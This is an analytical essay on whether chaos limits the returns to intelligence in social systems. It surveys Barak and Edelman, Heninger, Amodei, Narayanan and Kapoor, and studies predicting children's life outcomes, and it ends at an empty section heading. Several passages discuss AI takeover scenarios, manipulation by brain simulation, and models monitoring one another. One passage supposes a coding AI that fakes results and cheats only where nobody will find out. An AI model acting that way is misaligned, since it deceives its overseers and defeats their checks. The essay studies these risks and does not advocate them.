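# Does intelligence yield diminishing returns in acting on chaotic social systems?

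## Chaos, prediction and what "returns to intelligence" means

Returns to intelligence are the gains in performance an agent gets from becoming more intelligent. The phrase comes from economics, where the return to labour is the extra output from adding one worker while everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. A project that lacks data or has to wait for slow experiments may likewise gain little from more intelligence.

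Intelligence yields diminishing returns when each increase in it brings a smaller benefit than the last. Writers on the future of AI disagree about how sharply these returns diminish in acting on a society, for instance in winning an election, running an economy or seizing power. Some hold that a society's future becomes hard to predict so quickly that an AI far more intelligent than any person would plan little better than people do. Others reply that acting well rarely requires long-range forecasts, or that a slight advantage over one's rivals is enough. The answer matters for AI risk because some scenarios in which AI systems take control from people depend on the assumption that superior intelligence produces superior strategy.

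### Ten times what?

The simplest sceptical view is that an agent with ten times the intelligence need not have ten times the competence. This is hard to deny but also hard to use, because neither intelligence nor competence has a natural unit. An IQ test only places people relative to a population whose average is defined as 100, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70.

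*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats any two scales that rank agents in the same order as equally valid. It argues for using the scale on which every tenfold increase in effective training compute (raw computation, adjusted for better algorithms) adds a fixed amount of intelligence. The post's rough guess for that amount is 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. On such a scale, "ten times as intelligent" has no clear meaning.

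In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) considers hardware as a measure of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who claims this must explain what "intelligent" means here, and why intelligence in that sense should bring great power.

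Competence is also hard to measure. In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn (2020) asks whether a chess player who beats another every time is twice as good or a million times as good. Chess's Elo rating system is logarithmic, so every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in Elo ratings for chess and Go, with a similar pattern in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The returns in chess and Go look steeply diminishing when measured in Elo points, but the same gains are exponential growth when measured in odds.

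So the question needs to specify an input and an output. "Tenfold intelligence" could mean ten times the computation, the data, the precision of measurement or the speed of thought. The output could be how far ahead a forecast reaches, how accurate it is, or how often the agent gets its way. Thorstad considers a different output, the ability to design better AI. He rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in that ability. Returns could be high in AI design and low in politics, or the other way round.

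### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer Laplace with chaos theory. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Unlike Laplace's intellect, real forecasters know the starting state only approximately, so their forecasts of a chaotic system stay approximately correct only for a while.

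Nothing in this requires chance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains, the same starting state always leads to the same history, and the trouble comes entirely from not knowing which state the system started in. Mathematicians and scientists have no agreed definition of chaos. Scientists mostly use a test based on the Lyapunov exponent, written λ, which is the average exponential rate at which nearby states of a system separate. If λ is positive, they count the system as chaotic, and a small starting error e₀ grows as

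error(t) = e₀ · exp(λt)

A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance. A sensible tolerance is the error of a simple baseline such as the historical average, since past that point one might as well use the baseline. The time this takes is the prediction horizon, T. For weather, Heninger and Johnson put it at about ten days, after which large simulations do worse than a guess from the local climate record. To find T, set error(T) equal to the tolerance, divide both sides by e₀ and take logarithms:

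T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / e₀)

The difficulty arises because the horizon depends on the starting error only through its logarithm. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that errors double every month (λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per month) and that the starting error is one thousandth of the tolerance. It takes about ten doublings to multiply an error by a thousand, so the horizon is about ten months.

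| Starting error as a share of the tolerance | Precision, relative to the first row | Horizon in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1/10,000 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 1/100,000 | 100 | 16.6 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 19.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds 3.3 months to the prediction horizon. Doubling the horizon takes a thousand times the precision, and tripling it takes a million times.

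Guinn ran the experiment on about the simplest chaotic rule there is, which squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats once a second. If the number is an object's position in metres, and the first measurement is wrong by one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), the forecast holds for roughly 44 seconds and then fails for good. In a further test, Guinn counted a forecast as failed once it was off by more than 50%. Measuring a million times more precisely then extended the forecast from 49 seconds to 74. Measuring down to the Planck length, which is about 10²⁵ times finer than the original measurement and which Guinn takes as the physical limit, made the forecast last 3.14 times as long as the original. For three bodies moving under one another's gravity, the same improvement extended the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394, or 5.6 times as long, which is still a small gain for so much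 more precision.

A "tenfold" improvement might be in something other than precision, but it would then extend the forecast less. Taking ten times as many independent readings of the same quantity reduces the error of their average by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), which adds 1.7 months in the example. Ten times the computation allows a finer simulation but cannot recover details of the starting state that nobody measured. Amodei accepts that even an enormous increase in computing power extends prediction of a chaotic system only a little, and measurement error may cut the gain further. Ten times the speed does not let a forecaster predict further ahead, though it does allow more frequent restarts from new measurements.

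A forecaster can also extend the horizon by predicting a related quantity whose errors grow more slowly. The exponent λ sits outside the logarithm, so halving it doubles the horizon. If errors double every two months instead of every month, the forecaster gains as much at the old precision as from a thousandfold improvement in precision. Such quantities exist in some systems. Error growth is uneven, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that errors shrink for a time in some regions of even the 1963 weather model with which Edward Lorenz brought chaos to wide attention. Heninger and Johnson point out that in simple chaotic systems one can also predict the statistics of the motion long after its particular path becomes unpredictable. In messier systems, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. Intelligence plausibly helps most in choosing what to forecast, but the formula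 gives no estimate of how much.

The formula is also limited because λ strictly describes the growth of infinitely small errors. Real errors are finite, so they need not grow at a steady exponential rate, and they stop growing once they are as large as the system allows. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, recounts Lorenz's 1969 proposal that for some fluids, reducing the starting error past a certain point adds no prediction time. Even the logarithmic return would be too optimistic for those fluids.

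### Uncertainty that knowledge can and cannot remove

Heninger and Johnson attribute starting errors to the finite precision of instruments, theories untested in the conditions at hand, numerical error, outside forces that the forecaster ignored, and thermal and quantum noise. Better instruments and theories reduce some of these errors, but no agent can eliminate quantum noise, which eventually grows large enough to see in a chaotic system.

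For forecasts of social events the usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and perfect foresight scores 0.

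If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, a newcomer who forecasts 50% before every toss scores 0.25. Someone who has watched a few thousand tosses forecasts 70% and scores 0.21 on average, and nobody who knows only the coin's record can do better. Learning would therefore remove 0.04 of the newcomer's error but not the other 0.21. In general, if the true frequency is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the reducible error, and the second is the irreducible error, which would remain for the best possible forecaster with the information available.

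The 0.21 is irreducible only with the information available. If someone films the coin as it leaves the thumb and calculates its spin, some of that error becomes reducible. A superior forecaster can therefore beat people by reasoning better from the same facts or by getting more facts, and a limit on the gains from reasoning does not limit the gains from better information. Chaos eventually limits both, but it may limit one much sooner than the other.

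Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and it can be small for opposite reasons. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games as examples. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because people already play it perfectly. Planning a shot in pinball has little because nobody can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces. Chess had a lot, and computers now play it much better than the best humans.

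### Three claims that need separate arguments

The mathematics supports the claim that long-range prediction gets exponentially harder, because every extra month of foresight multiplies the precision needed by a constant factor. Discussions of superintelligence often conflate this with two further claims, that better prediction adds little to success in acting and that a smarter agent gains little over its rivals. Guinn concludes from modest gains in the prediction horizon that superintelligent machines may be barely more capable than people. Heninger and Johnson are more guarded, but they also infer diminishing returns from limits on prediction, arguing that intelligence is much less useful without better forecasts to plan on.

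The difficulty of extending a forecast does not determine how useful the extension is. If the forecaster whose horizon rose from 10 months to 13.3 works for a firm that must commit to a new factory twelve months before it knows the demand, the extra 3.3 months make the forecast long enough to use. If the firm had to commit six months ahead, the improvement would add nothing, because the old forecast was already long enough, and at twenty-four months neither forecast would help. The horizon follows the same logarithm in all three cases. An agent can also do better without predicting further ahead. AI Impacts observes that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

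A small gain in prediction can produce a large advantage over rivals. Guinn concedes this near the end of the paper. A program that predicts the stock market five seconds further ahead than its competitors can dominate trading, and a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern similarly criticizes arguments that computational difficulty will keep AI weak, because they leave out nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence. Such returns can come from repetition. An agent that wins 55% of independent rounds will win a best-of-101 match about 84% of the time. This requires many rounds and an agent that can survive losing the early ones. In a one-time contest, its chance of winning is still 55%.

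Limits on prediction also do not imply that a superintelligence would have only a small advantage over people. The limits apply to everyone, and they do not indicate how far below them people now are. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replaces "superintelligence" with "humans" in the sceptical argument, which then proves that people cannot plan either. The conclusion that a superintelligence would gain little requires a further assumption that people have already found most of the regularity, and chaos theory gives no reason to believe that. AI Impacts accepts that chaos lowers the marginal benefit of intelligence, but does not think it brings the advantage close to zero.

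A system can be predictable and still offer no returns to further intelligence. Tic-tac-toe has no chaos, and anyone can foresee every line of play, but a superintelligence would have no advantage over a child who has learned to force a draw.

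## The case that chaos limits long-range planning

In the most developed version of the sceptical view, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that even an extremely capable AI would not have much of an advantage in long-term planning, because events that depend on many people over a long time are too unpredictable for very elaborate strategies to pay off. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that someone could build an AI that pursues plans lasting years.

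They argue against the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests and become powerful enough to destroy much or all of humanity. They take seriously the harm people could do with AI, but treat it as a separate problem.

### Where skill pays

Barak and Edelman classify goals as short-term or long-term by whether anyone can judge the result on its own merits. An engineer who designs a bridge has a short-term goal, even if the bridge will stand for a century, because other engineers can test the design before construction starts. The head of a company or a country has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until its results are known. Picking stocks to maximise next week's return is short-term, and maximising a company's value over the next decade is long-term. They still count a system that drives a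 car or trades shares autonomously as short-term AI.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that real occupations do not divide neatly into short-term and long-term work. Mathematicians may follow a research programme for decades before anyone knows whether it will work, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter. This objection weakens the essay's examples more than its distinction, since such a programme would count as long-term by Barak and Edelman's own definition. But it does mean that some of the work they expect AI to do best, such as science, is partly long-term.

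According to this argument, skill at first matters more as one looks further ahead, because coming close to the best possible forecast takes more data, computation and ability. Past the prediction horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple baseline that anyone can apply, so extra skill gives no advantage.

The earlier example of errors that double every month produces a curve of this kind. If one forecaster's starting error is one thousandth of the tolerance and another's is a thousand times smaller than that, both have usable forecasts for the first ten months. From month ten to month twenty, only the second forecaster does, and after that neither has an advantage over the baseline.

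Barak and Edelman's model case is weather forecasting, where large simulations are worth running for forecasts days to weeks ahead. They believe economic forecasting follows a similar pattern. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions where effort helps, and to skip those that a rule of thumb can answer and those on which the best statistical model does no better than chance.

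Barak and Edelman call the curve a cartoon, and its axes have no numbers. It gives a reason to expect that returns to skill fall at some horizon, but for an election or a coup that horizon could be a month or thirty years. Society may also differ from the weather in an important way, because weather fluctuates around a fairly stable climate, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries without returning to an average. An agent that spends decades accumulating them does not need to foresee particular events. Barak and Edelman could answer that a simple trend line captures this growth too, so predicting it takes no special skill. But skill may matter a great deal for gaining a large share of the growth, which is much harder than predicting that an economy will grow.

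AI Impacts argues that the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall as a system becomes more chaotic, even though the marginal benefit of intelligence does. A rule of thumb may be easy to apply, but finding good rules and knowing when to use them can be hard.

### An AI chief executive and an AI adviser

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI to set its strategy. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends one, with a reason managers can check against a measure they understand. For example, it might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decision and can then see whether market share rises.

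An AI chief executive would choose an entire strategy. The individual steps might not improve any measure of the company's performance, and the strategy would work only if the company followed it to the end. Chess engines sometimes sacrifice a queen for similar reasons, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The company's owners would have to trust the AI's strategy without being able to check it.

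Barak and Edelman find AI advisers plausible but see little or no evidence that the chief executive's kind of strategy works outside games. The rules of chess are fixed, but in business a new law or a competitor's change of mind can remove the option on which the whole plan depended. They also consider an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition, whose decisions turn out well for reasons it cannot explain. They cannot rule this out, but they saw no support for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept it.

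This comparison leaves out an AI that runs a company the way a good human executive does, only faster and with more information. Such an AI could outperform people without deep, inexplicable plans. The argument shows at most that it would gain little from adding them.

Barak and Edelman also argue that people resisting a hostile AI, unlike a person playing chess against an engine, would have AI programmers, security analysts and advisers of their own. They therefore think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people aided by short-term AI. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. Both firms have AI's advantages in short-term work, so the all-AI firm's only advantage is better long-range strategy, which they expect to be small.

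One of their footnotes makes this less reassuring. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, and presume the human would now be superfluous. The comparison is imperfect because chess is far more predictable than business, but it shows that a person can stop adding anything to a team once the AI is good enough. AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

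Barak and Edelman are confident in the human side partly because they think individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck on human achievement since language developed. They estimate that the scientific revolution led to a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, which people achieved with the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors. Newton got further than Archimedes because he was born later and had more knowledge to build on. Loss of control would require a second leap, in which AI becomes as superior to people as people are to other animals. They expect AI to add to humanity's collective ability instead.

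But AI systems can also work collectively. Amodei describes powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that can collaborate, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If collective intelligence made humanity powerful, this is a reason to take AI's advantage seriously even if no single copy is a brilliant strategist.

### What loss of control would require

Barak and Edelman hold that loss of control depends on two hypotheses:

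- A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
- In several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

If the second hypothesis were true, any country or company that limited itself to short-term AI would fall badly behind. They consider the hypothesis necessary for a hostile AI to overpower humanity, because the AI would face future humans equipped with short-term AI, not only today's humans. Their first reason for doubting the hypothesis is diminishing returns at long horizons, and their other reasons concern how developers build AI.

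Developers might be able to extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a complex AI could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker. And if performance follows fixed scaling laws in data and computation, an AI cannot improve itself without limit just by rewriting its own code.

Training an AI directly on long-range goals is difficult because the reward comes only at the end. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts at a 100-step task will then reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task will, so the system rarely gets a useful signal. Barak and Edelman therefore expect that developers will train powerful systems on short tasks, such as predicting the next word, and that most of the systems' abilities will come from this training. They estimate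 that a worker takes in about two million tokens (word fragments) a year, while future AIs will train on a trillion. That equals half a million years of a worker's experience, although they put it at five million.

They add that a system trained on short tasks will consistently develop a long-term goal only if the goal is connected with doing well on those tasks. Their example is the language model GPT-3. If a model wrote "blah" over and over, its next word would soon be very easy to predict, so a model with the goal of maximizing its total score would make a few bad predictions at first in order to make many good ones later. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

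Some of this is out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train the leading models.

Loss of control may not even require the second hypothesis. An AI no better than people at long-range strategy could still be dangerous if it was far better at hacking and engineering and people depended on similar systems for their defence. The outcome would then depend on whether the defending systems did what people wanted, rather than on chaos.

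Developers might also create long-term goals by accident. Suppose they reward a coding system when its software looks successful in the first hour of use, and later penalise it whenever they discover that it faked the results. The system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to look further ahead and cheat only where nobody will ever find out. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals in this way, but they expect this to be easier to prevent than aligning an AI deliberately built to pursue such goals.

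Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, returned to some of these questions in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). It describes exponential growth in AI capabilities and alignment that is improving, but not enough to match the higher stakes. He points to a graph by the evaluation organisation METR that shows the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This growth does not by itself refute the 2022 essay, because a month-long programming project is still a short-term goal in the essay's sense if someone can test the finished program.

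In online comments from 2026, Barak argues that current models have no agenda beyond the task in front of them, and that developers can therefore use one copy of a model to monitor another. He would change his mind if models began to act in ways that only a persistent long-term goal could explain, with the same goal appearing whatever role the model was in. He would also change it if a company deployed a model as a single entity that talks to everyone and remembers everything, instead of as many separate copies with limited information. He advises safety researchers to look for work with a measurable effect within one or a few years, because he considers the future beyond that extremely uncertain. These comments are consistent with the essay's argument about long-range planning.

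### Twelve bounces

Barak and Edelman use "chaotic" loosely, to mean that small differences at the start have large effects later. For a strictly chaotic system, one can calculate the limit on prediction. Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) does this for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of length L between them. The ball rolls without friction, bounces perfectly and keeps a constant speed. The aim is to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

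Suppose the ball's true path runs a tiny distance e to one side of the predicted path. Because the disk is round, the ball strikes it at a point where the surface faces a slightly different direction, by an angle of at least e/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the true and predicted paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2e/R to each other. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them has grown to at least

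new error = (2L/R) · e

Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) would then be at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster could no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger expects the friction, slope and ball-kicking bumpers of a real table to make prediction even harder.

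The number of bounces a player can predict grows only logarithmically with precision, as in any chaotic system. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a millionfold gain in precision adds fewer than nine. Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit that quantum mechanics imposes, which is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The uncertainty principle would allow a player to measure the ball's position perhaps ten million times more precisely than that, but this would add only about ten bounces.

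This limit still leaves room to predict better than people do. Twelve bounces is four times as many as the player with tenth-of-a-millimetre knowledge can predict. Heninger himself suggests that a superintelligence could outpredict people after eight bounces if it designed sharper cameras or more precisely machined tables.

Heninger and Johnson accept that when the statistics of the motion stay predictable, a forecaster can use them to build a coarser model that small errors do not disturb. They also accept that a superintelligence might predict these statistics better than people do. The method fails if the statistics drift or if the chaos is multistable, meaning that the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it started. Some regularities survive even then, such as the way energy is spread across large and small eddies in a turbulent fluid. A superintelligence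 might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that the chaos has made unpredictable.

AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to persuasion. An AI might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing many messages on the simulation and sending whichever worked best. But AI Impacts estimates that errors in chaotic networks of neurons grow on a timescale of less than a second, so the simulation would quickly stop matching the person. The AI would then have to rely on general rules about how people behave, much as human persuaders do. This is a good argument against manipulation by brain simulation, but it does not show how effective the general rules could become, and advertisers and fraudsters already do well without such simulations. AI Impacts suggests checking how well the most capable human brainwashing works, but acknowledges that it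 has not done so.

### What pinball players actually do

Heninger concludes from the calculation that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. But he also explains that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat.

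Gwern makes this concession the main objection. Predicting an untouched ball is a different task from controlling one with flippers, and professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until fatigue stops them. Gwern also observes that Heninger's conclusion about skill doesn't depend on the calculated figure of twelve bounces, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion from 120 or 1,200. And chaos theory doesn't rule out other ways to get a high score, such as moving the ball with a magnet, reprogramming the machine, or paying a professional to play.

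Gwern is right about the inference from prediction to skill. If experts can already play until they are exhausted, more intelligence would add little to how long the ball stays in play, but that is mainly because people are already very good at this, rather than because the bounces are unpredictable.

The calculation does rule out plans that depend on where the ball will be after many bounces, and similar plans in human affairs. AI Impacts describes a story that circulates about superintelligent AI, in which the AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for people to understand, that ends with nanofactories able to kill everyone. If any link in the chain is chaotic and the AI cannot intervene again, no amount of intelligence will make the plan reliable. The same limit applies to any agent that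 can act only once or must commit long before the result.

An agent that can keep acting and choose where to act is in a much better position. To do what the pinball professional does, an AI would need situations in politics or business that it could reliably return to and exploit. It would also need its rivals to fail to stop it, a problem pinball players do not have. Whether acting this way can replace long-range prediction is a separate question from Heninger's argument.

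AI Impacts lists related limits on its own case. It is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and people can sometimes redesign a system to remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and can sometimes control which chaotic pattern occurs. In December 2025 the page was still marked as under review, but AI Impacts had not changed it since April 2023. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's introduction to the project added that omniscience is the wrong comparison, because an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient.

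### Chaos as one limit among several

Amodei gives chaos a smaller role. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale, and he lists five things that can hold an intelligent agent back:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow or people reply
- missing data
- intrinsic complexity, which includes chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
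- the laws of physics

He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. In his view, these limits severely restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but it can later be used to get around many of them. For example, particle physicists who lack data cannot reach the right theory by reasoning alone, but greater intelligence could help them build a bigger accelerator sooner. Only some limits, such as physical laws, are absolute.

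This claim about diminishing returns does not depend on limits to prediction. An AI that foresaw exactly which drug would work might still have to wait for a clinical trial. Amodei also expects the limits to dampen the effect of AI that builds better AI, since factors other than intelligence would increasingly limit the resulting systems.

Amodei's way of judging the returns in a field is more useful than the list. In biology, he notes, a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and poorly funded, so money was not the main constraint. He concludes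 that returns to intelligence in biology are high, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He is less confident about economies, which he suspects are a bit like a classical chaotic system. He doubts that even a powerful AI could centrally plan an entire economy, because so much of the complexity is irreducible and people have to manage it locally. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson offered him the counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber are beginning to hold enough central data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

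Yet Amodei also thinks intelligence has had high returns in the decisions that lifted countries out of poverty. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Their planners used a few powerful policies, such as promoting exports, rather than controlling everything. Amodei thinks AI finance ministers and central bankers could plausibly match or exceed that growth rate.

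## The case that people are already near the limit of prediction

Chaos limits how well anyone can predict, but we can't infer from this how close people already are to the limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that many social tasks have a high irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove, and that trained people already perform close to that limit. They think AI far outperforms people at chess because chess rewards very fast calculation, while few important real-world tasks do.

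Their main example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at it, particularly those who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting prediction is concrete enough to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they are unsure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. (Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) If an AI beat expert teams only because its probabilities were better calibrated, both sides could claim to be right.

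Irreducible error can be large even for something about to happen, so this view does not need chaos, which makes forecasts worse only as they reach further ahead. Someone who knows only a bent coin's record, for example, is as uncertain about the next toss as about the thousandth. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people have already found most of the regularity there is to find, an assumption that the argument from chaos needed but lacked.

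### Two sources of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to split a forecaster's error into two parts. Suppose the task is to predict children's school grades. Y is a child's actual grade, X is everything the forecaster knows about the child, and f(X) is the forecast. Children with the same X look identical to the forecaster, so they all get the same forecast. The best forecast for such a group is its average grade, m(X). Then

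expected squared error = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

where E stands for the average over all children. The first term is the irreducible error, which measures how much children who look identical to the forecaster differ from one another. The second is the reducible error, or learning error, which measures how far the forecasts are from the best possible ones. There is no third term because, within each group, the children's deviations from their average cancel out. For a yes-or-no event, this becomes the earlier formula for the bent coin.

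Researchers often report accuracy as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that do no better than predicting the average.

A low R² does not show which kind of error dominates. Suppose a model scores 0.2, leaving 80% of the variation in grades unexplained. If all of that is irreducible, nobody could do better with the same data. If irreducible error accounts for only 20% of the variation and learning error for the other 60%, a better method could raise the score to 0.8. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to compare the grades of many children with identical records, but with thousands of variables per child, no two records match.

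### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay states a worldview rather than defends it, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Four studies are especially relevant, but they are not fully independent: the sociologist Duncan Watts is an author of all four, and Narayanan of the largest collaboration among them.

That collaboration was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The variables came from surveys, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. Researchers used them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, eviction, material hardship and whether the child's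 main carer had lost a job. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, at age nine.

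The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth. Combining them improved accuracy only a little, and every team did badly on the same few families, mostly those with unusual outcomes. This could be because the remaining error was irreducible, but all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, which may have been too few for any of their methods.

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The interviews pointed to several sources of irreducible error:

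- **Later events.** A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He was at an online school, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered once his mother found out.
- **Things nobody asked about.** Lola did much better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04). An elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had all helped her or her mother, but the survey had not measured this network.
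- **Coarse answers.** Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She had told the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

Only Charles's case involves an event that happened after the survey data ended. A forecaster who knew more about Lola and Hennessey at age nine could have predicted their outcomes better, so those errors are irreducible only for someone limited to the survey. Even Charles's grades would have been easier to predict a month before the end of term than six years ahead.

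But more data would not necessarily solve the problem. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the model has more possible patterns to learn from the same number of families. Even a model limited to 1,000 variables chosen by an expert, and to their separate and pairwise effects, would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. The interviews also produced no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

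### Richer data and newer methods

One could reply that failure with one dataset shows the limits of that dataset, not of prediction in general. Salganik and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which cover six outcomes from one survey of one group of people.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested whether the choice of outcomes explained the poor predictions. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen and trained up to 15,160 models for each. Predictability varied widely, but most outcomes were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

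This makes it unlikely that the organisers of the original contest happened to choose six unusually difficult outcomes. It is weaker evidence of what better data or methods could do, because Cantrell and colleagues studied the same families and used only established machine-learning techniques, with at most 50 variables in each model. A system that could read thousands of pages of notes about a family, and already knew a lot about how families work, might need far fewer examples. Lundberg and colleagues had seen no sign that any expert had such knowledge, and doubted that anyone ever would.

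Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling life outcomes unpredictable, because an outcome is hard to predict only relative to some set of information, and nobody can know what researchers will be able to measure in future. They also note that predictability depends on what is being predicted. It is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when, and how someone will vote at the next election than how they will vote three elections from now. They see early signs of high accuracy in work that uses government records or essays written by children.

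The evidence for this is mixed. Yan and Rahal cite, among other studies, Savcisens and colleagues (2024), who trained a model similar to a language model on Danish government records. Cantrell and colleagues cite the same study as part of a literature that typically finds low predictability, though this varies by outcome and dataset. Lundberg and colleagues write that government and company records cover many more people than surveys do, but may contain less useful information about each person.

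If the limit is unknowable, as Yan and Rahal argue, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot establish that people are near it, nor can their critics establish that it is far away.

### Running history more than once

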